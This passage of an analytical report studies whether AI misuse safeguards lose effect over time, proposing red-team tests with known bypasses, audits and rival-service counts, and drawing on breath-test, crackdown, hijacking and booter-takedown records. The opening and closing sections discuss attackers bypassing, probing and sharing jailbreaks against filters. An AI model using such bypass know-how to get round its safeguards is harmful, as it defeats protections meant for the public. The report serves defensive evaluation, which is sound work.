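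Expert testers would attack the same version of the safeguard every month, with a fixed budget of hours and new people each time. A second team would be given the best known bypass and record how long it still takes to get each harmful answer. This second team would have little left to learn, so its times are the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much the safeguard slows attackers who already know how to bypass it. The test requires keeping the safeguard unchanged for at least some accounts, which conflicts with the daily retraining that helps keep attackers out.

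Finally, the developer would need counts from rival services and an estimate of what those counts would have been without the safeguard, as in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study. If the developer records 600 fewer cases a week and its rivals record 450 more than expected, the total has fallen by only 150. Models that people run on their own computers leave no logs that others can count, so the developer would have to use requests on forums as a proxy for their misuse.

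Together, these measurements could distinguish explanations that look the same in a developer's own records.

| What happened | Recorded misuse | Audit sample | Time needed with a known bypass | Rival services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse still takes effort after learning | Falls, stays low | Falls, stays low | Long | No rise |
| Casual misusers left for good | Falls, stays low | Falls, stays low | Short | No rise |
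| The surprise wore off | Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises | Short | No rise |
| Attackers learned to hide | Falls, stays low | Falls, then rises | Short | No rise |
| Misusers moved elsewhere | Falls, stays low | Falls, stays low | Long or short | Rise |

Real results would be a mixture of these, and only the developer could run the rollout and the audit. But where a model answers in public, outsiders can do part of the work without the developer's permission. If Fontana and colleagues repeated their count of Grok's images every few months, using the same rules and detector for all samples, they could at least show whether abuse on X is rising or falling.

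## Longer records from policing, road safety and cybercrime

Claude Fable 5's safeguards are less than six months old, and public records of misuse after a new AI safeguard are short and patchy. Older measures against drink-driving, street crime, hijacking and paid cyberattacks have better records. Researchers followed some for months and others for years, often long enough to see whether the first gains lasted.

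### Britain's breath tests

Britain's Road Safety Act came into force in October 1967. It made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and it let police demand a breath test from drivers who had an accident, broke a traffic law or seemed to have been drinking. The main penalty, a year without a licence, had existed since 1962, so the Act raised the chance of conviction but left the punishment largely unchanged.

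Ross (1981), in *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver*, reports that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by 66% between September and October 1967. They barely changed during weekday commuting hours, when few drivers have been drinking. People bought as much alcohol and drove as far as before, but fewer drove after drinking. The share who said they drove home from the pub fell from 49% to 37%.

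The gain then shrank year by year. The last column below is calculated from Ross's figures.

| Year | Share of road deaths between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. | Part of the first fall that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 28.3% | – |
| 1967–68 | 21.3% | 100% |
| 1968–69 | 22.5% | 83% |
| 1969–70 | 24.3% | 57% |
| 1970–71 | 25.0% | 47% |
| 1971–72 | 25.7% | 37% |
| 1972–73 | 26.2% | 30% |

Half of the gain was gone after about three years. The adaptive expectations rule matches this series well if drivers corrected 21% of their error each year, which would leave 79%, 62%, 49%, 39% and 31% of the gain after each of the first five years. Friedman's estimates for inflation imply a slightly slower rate of 14% a year. But a version in which drivers learned faster and a fifth of the gain was permanent fits only slightly worse, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gain would eventually have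 disappeared.

Ross's explanation is that drivers at first greatly overestimated their chance of a breath test. The government had spent £350,000 on publicity, and arguments about the Act kept it in the news long after that campaign ended. But in 1970 police gave about one test for every two million miles driven. At that rate, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would expect one test every 200 years, though drunk drivers faced a higher chance because police chose whom to test. After enough trips without a test, drivers learned that the risk was small.

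This is the closest match to a lagging expectation in any of these records. Drivers acted on a belief about something the authorities controlled, then corrected that belief through experience while the law stayed the same. They didn't need to find a way round the test. Weaker enforcement can't explain the fading, since police were giving more than twice as many tests a month by early 1971 as in 1967.

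Two police campaigns in Cheshire in 1975 support Ross's explanation. For one week in July, police tested every driver they investigated at night for a crash or traffic offence, without publicising it. They gave 284 tests, up from 31 in the same period a year earlier, but serious crashes did not fall. They ran a similar campaign for most of September. This time the public found out, motoring clubs and local politicians protested, and serious crashes fell significantly. The July trial was too short to be conclusive, but the difference suggests that drivers responded more to news of the tests than to the tests themselves.

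Nobody asked drivers how likely they thought a test was, and Ross accepts that this part of the explanation is speculative. It also doesn't fully fit the figures for drivers who died in crashes. The share over the legal limit fell from 32% to 20% after the Act, but by 1975 it had reached 38%. Learning could explain a return to 32%, but something else must have pushed the share higher, possibly a general rise in drinking. If drinking was rising, it may also have caused some of the earlier increase, and the Act may still have been preventing deaths that a simple comparison with 1967 would miss.

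Road safety campaigners believe that much of the gain lasted. According to Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents figures in the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Forty years of the breathalyser* (2007), deaths and serious injuries involving a drinking driver fell from about 13,000 a year before the Act to about 10,000 ten years later. The society was campaigning for a lower limit at the time, and a fall over ten years could have many causes. Snortum (1990), in *Drinking-Driving Compliance in Great Britain*, considers the law both as a threat and as a "moral eye-opener". Drivers who had come to think drink-driving was wrong would have no reason to resume it when they learned that tests were rare.

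Ross found the same rise and fall in every country with a long enough record. Ross (1984), in *Social Control Through Deterrence*, says drink-driving usually took several months to a few years to return to its earlier level. Laws that only made penalties harsher had no visible effect. Ross cites an American estimate that a driver would have to commit 200 to 2,000 drink-driving offences to be arrested once, and suggests that people can dismiss any penalty when the risk is that low. This counts against the idea that rare, severe penalties deter as well as frequent, mild ones, though that idea holds for the fully informed people in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model.

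### Police crackdowns

A crackdown is a sudden, large increase in police presence, penalties or threats of arrest, aimed at particular offences or places. In a 1990 review of 18 case studies, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman found that 15 crackdowns deterred offenders at first, but only two of these had long-term effects. In most of the long crackdowns that worked at first, the effect soon began to shrink, sometimes even when police maintained or increased the pressure.

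Five of the studies recorded what happened after a crackdown ended, and all five found that some deterrence continued, which Sherman calls a "free bonus". In two cases it lasted longer than the crackdown. An expectations lag would explain both findings, since offenders need time to learn that a crackdown is less dangerous than they feared, and more time to learn that it is over.

Sherman therefore suggested keeping crackdowns short and rotating them across targets. Suppose a crackdown adds 10 percentage points to the risk of arrest in one neighbourhood, and publicity makes offenders believe this at once. After the police leave, the extra risk that offenders perceive shrinks by 30% a week. A one-week crackdown then produces 10 points of perceived risk in the first week, 7 in the second and 4.9 in the third, or about 33 in total. A ten-week crackdown produces about 123 in total, or about 12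 per week of policing. If deterrence is proportional to perceived risk, ten one-week crackdowns in ten neighbourhoods deter nearly three times as much crime as one ten-week crackdown.

Rotation has this advantage only because offenders notice sooner when police arrive than when they leave. If offenders closed 30% of the gap each week in both cases, a one-week crackdown would produce 10 points in total and a ten-week crackdown would produce 100, so rotation would gain nothing.

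Rotation also relies on offenders being uncertain about the policy. Once they know that police spend one week in ten in each neighbourhood, but not which week, they should estimate the extra risk at one point in every neighbourhood. That totals 10 points a week across the ten neighbourhoods, which leaves no bonus. Sherman's bonus is therefore itself a surprise effect, and it could fade if rotation became routine. Sherman acknowledged that the policy raised ethical and legal questions, and proposed experiments to test how well it worked.

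### Metal detectors and displaced crime

A metal detector's effect depends much less on what people believe, because it screens every passenger. A hijacker who knows exactly how it works still has trouble carrying a gun through it. It should therefore reduce hijacking mostly by making it harder, though hijackers can choose a different kind of attack.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such a switch in quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They estimated each policy's effect using a model in which every type of attack can depend on earlier levels of the others. They found that the metal detectors installed in American airports in 1973 reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings and sieges.

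Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had earlier judged metal detectors the most successful of four antiterrorism policies. The two results are compatible, because a measure can work very well against its target and still move some of the harm elsewhere. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains the switch by comparing terrorist groups to businesses, which use less of anything that becomes more expensive.

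The new attacks can also be worse than the old ones. In an article by NSF, the American science funding agency, Sandler concludes that when terrorists attacked people instead of well-protected buildings, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people. Counting only incidents would make this look like progress.

The evidence for displacement is less certain. A research summary from Public Safety Canada, a government department, also reports that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but it says only that attackers may shift to other attacks. It adds that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

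Measures that prevent ordinary crime often don't displace it. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder to commit, for example with better locks. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for side effects. Crime appeared to have moved in 26% of these checks. In 27%, crime appeared to have fallen beyond the measure's target as well, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, when some crime does move, the amount tends to be smaller than what the measure prevented.

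These percentages are a rough guide. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is weaker than showing that either occurred. An evaluation can also miss displacement to places or crimes it doesn't measure. For example, a study of burglary on neighbouring streets would miss a burglar who took up card fraud. Some diffusion of benefits may also be temporary. If crime falls on the next street because burglars wrongly assume that the new locks are there too, the benefit should shrink as they find out.

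### Takedowns of attack-for-hire websites

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks, with subscriptions starting at a few dollars a month. Many customers have little technical skill and want, for example, to knock an opponent off an online game. This case resembles AI misuse more than the others do, because an online service gives unskilled people a harmful ability.

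*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared the weekly number of attacks with the number expected from the trend and the season. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web addresses, which took seven booters offline at once, and attacks ran 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. The removal of Webstresser, then the largest booter, in April 2018 cut attacks by 21% for three weeks. The longest fall, 30% for 13 weeks, began in October 2016, when the hacking site HackForums closed the section where booters advertised. The closure made booters harder to find but took none offline.

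Collier and colleagues identified unusual drops in the data first and then matched them to events, so some drops may have had other causes. Events could also increase attacks. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% after the Webstresser takedown, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led it.

A larger operation began in December 2022, when police seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those in business. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that attacks fell by 20% to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. They say the 2018 drop lasted about as long, although Collier and colleagues had estimated that it lasted ten weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the takedown may have caused only part of the drop.

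Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Their new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, but attacks still recovered. The two largest booters had survived, and new small ones opened. Measuring only traffic to the seized booters would therefore have overstated the operation's lasting effect.

The second wave, in May 2023, had no statistically significant effect, and all 11 booters that police seized came back. Operators had apparently learned to prepare, since the typical operator needed only two hours to get a site working after registering its new address, compared with eight after the first wave.

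The second wave's results don't show that takedowns become less effective when police repeat them, because that wave covered only 13 addresses, compared with 49 in the first. If each seizure had been as effective as before, attacks would have fallen by only about 5% to 11%, which is hard to detect in such noisy data.

Customers seem to have adapted less than operators. About 75% of the IP addresses that visited the seized sites visited only one of them, so many customers may have known of only one booter. Collier and colleagues also cite a study which found that, after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Some of the rest may have gone to other booters, but the small inconvenience of changing payment method evidently put many people off vDOS.

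From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency took a much cheaper approach, buying Google adverts that warned people searching for booters that these attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets kept rising, and growth in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues think the adverts discouraged newcomers, many of whom had thought using a booter was effectively legal. In this case people learned something true and misuse stopped growing, the reverse of what happened with the breath tests. But newcomers who had never seen the warning kept arriving, so the agency would have had to keep paying for the adverts.

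### The cases compared

| Case | First effect | Time to fade | What remained | How people responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breath tests, 1967 | Night share of road deaths fell from 28.3% to 21.3% | Half gone in about three years | 30% of the fall after five years | Learned that the risk was low |
| Police crackdowns | Deterrence in 15 of 18 cases | Often soon, even with police still present | Some deterrence after the end, in all five studies that checked | Learned the risk, with a delay |
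| Airport metal detectors, 1973 | Fewer hijackings | No fading reported | Fewer hijackings, more kidnappings and assassinations | Moved to other attacks |
| Situational crime prevention | Varied | Varied | Crime moved in 26% of checks, and benefits spread in 27% | Some moved, but most checks found no sign of it |
| Booter takedown, 2018 | Attacks 32% below expected | 10 weeks | One booter with about 60% of the market | Moved to other booters |
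| Booter takedown, 2022 | Attacks down 20–40% | About six weeks | 23 of 48 booters gone | Moved to other booters, and operators reopened |
| Booter takedown, 2023 | No significant effect | – | All 11 booters back | Operators reopened faster |
| Warning adverts, 2017–18 | Growth in British attacks stopped | Growth resumed within months of the end | No clear lasting effect | Learned that attacks were illegal |

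### What carries over to AI safeguards

Account bans and threats of prosecution are the safeguards most like breath tests. If a developer announces strict monitoring but rarely acts on what it finds, attackers will probably discover this, and Ross's evidence suggests that harsher penalties won't make up for it. But a developer can use a classifier to check every request, whereas the British police managed one test per two million miles. If attackers correctly believe that every request is checked, they won't learn otherwise from experience. Banned users may still open new accounts, however.

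Identity checks and payment controls are more like metal detectors. The PayPal figure suggests that such obstacles can turn away a large share of casual customers.

The three-year half-life of the breath-test gain should not carry over to jailbreaks. British drivers had to learn mostly from personal experience, because whether one driver was caught revealed little about another's risk, whereas attackers can copy one another's jailbreaks. The nearest British equivalent to a jailbreak was the "hip-flask" defence, in which a driver drank more after an accident so that a later test could not show how much alcohol was in their blood while driving. This required nerve and a chance to drink before the police arrived. For determined attackers, the booter market's recovery within weeks is probably a better guide.

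Rotating crackdowns could work for safeguards that attackers can't see. A developer with few human reviewers might move them between fraud, hacking and harassment without announcing which one they are checking that week. Rotating a filter makes less sense, because an attacker can find out whether it is on by sending one request. Rotating the filter would also leave each category unprotected most of the time, which is unacceptable if a single answer could do serious harm.

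Displacement is probably more common with AI than the 26% that Guerette and Bowers found. Moving from one chatbot to another takes less effort than moving from burglary to fraud. An open-weight model is also harder to remove than a booter, because police can seize a booter again when it reopens but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

Publicity may also affect AI filters differently from breath tests. It seems to have made breath tests more effective, but news of a strong filter attracts people who want to break it, as happened within days of Fable's launch.

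The older records also drew on independent data. The British government could see its gain fading because road statistics included fatal crashes whether or not police had tested the driver. Researchers could count denial-of-service attacks with their own decoy machines, without relying on data from the booter services. By contrast, the clearest evidence of most AI misuse is in the developer's private logs.
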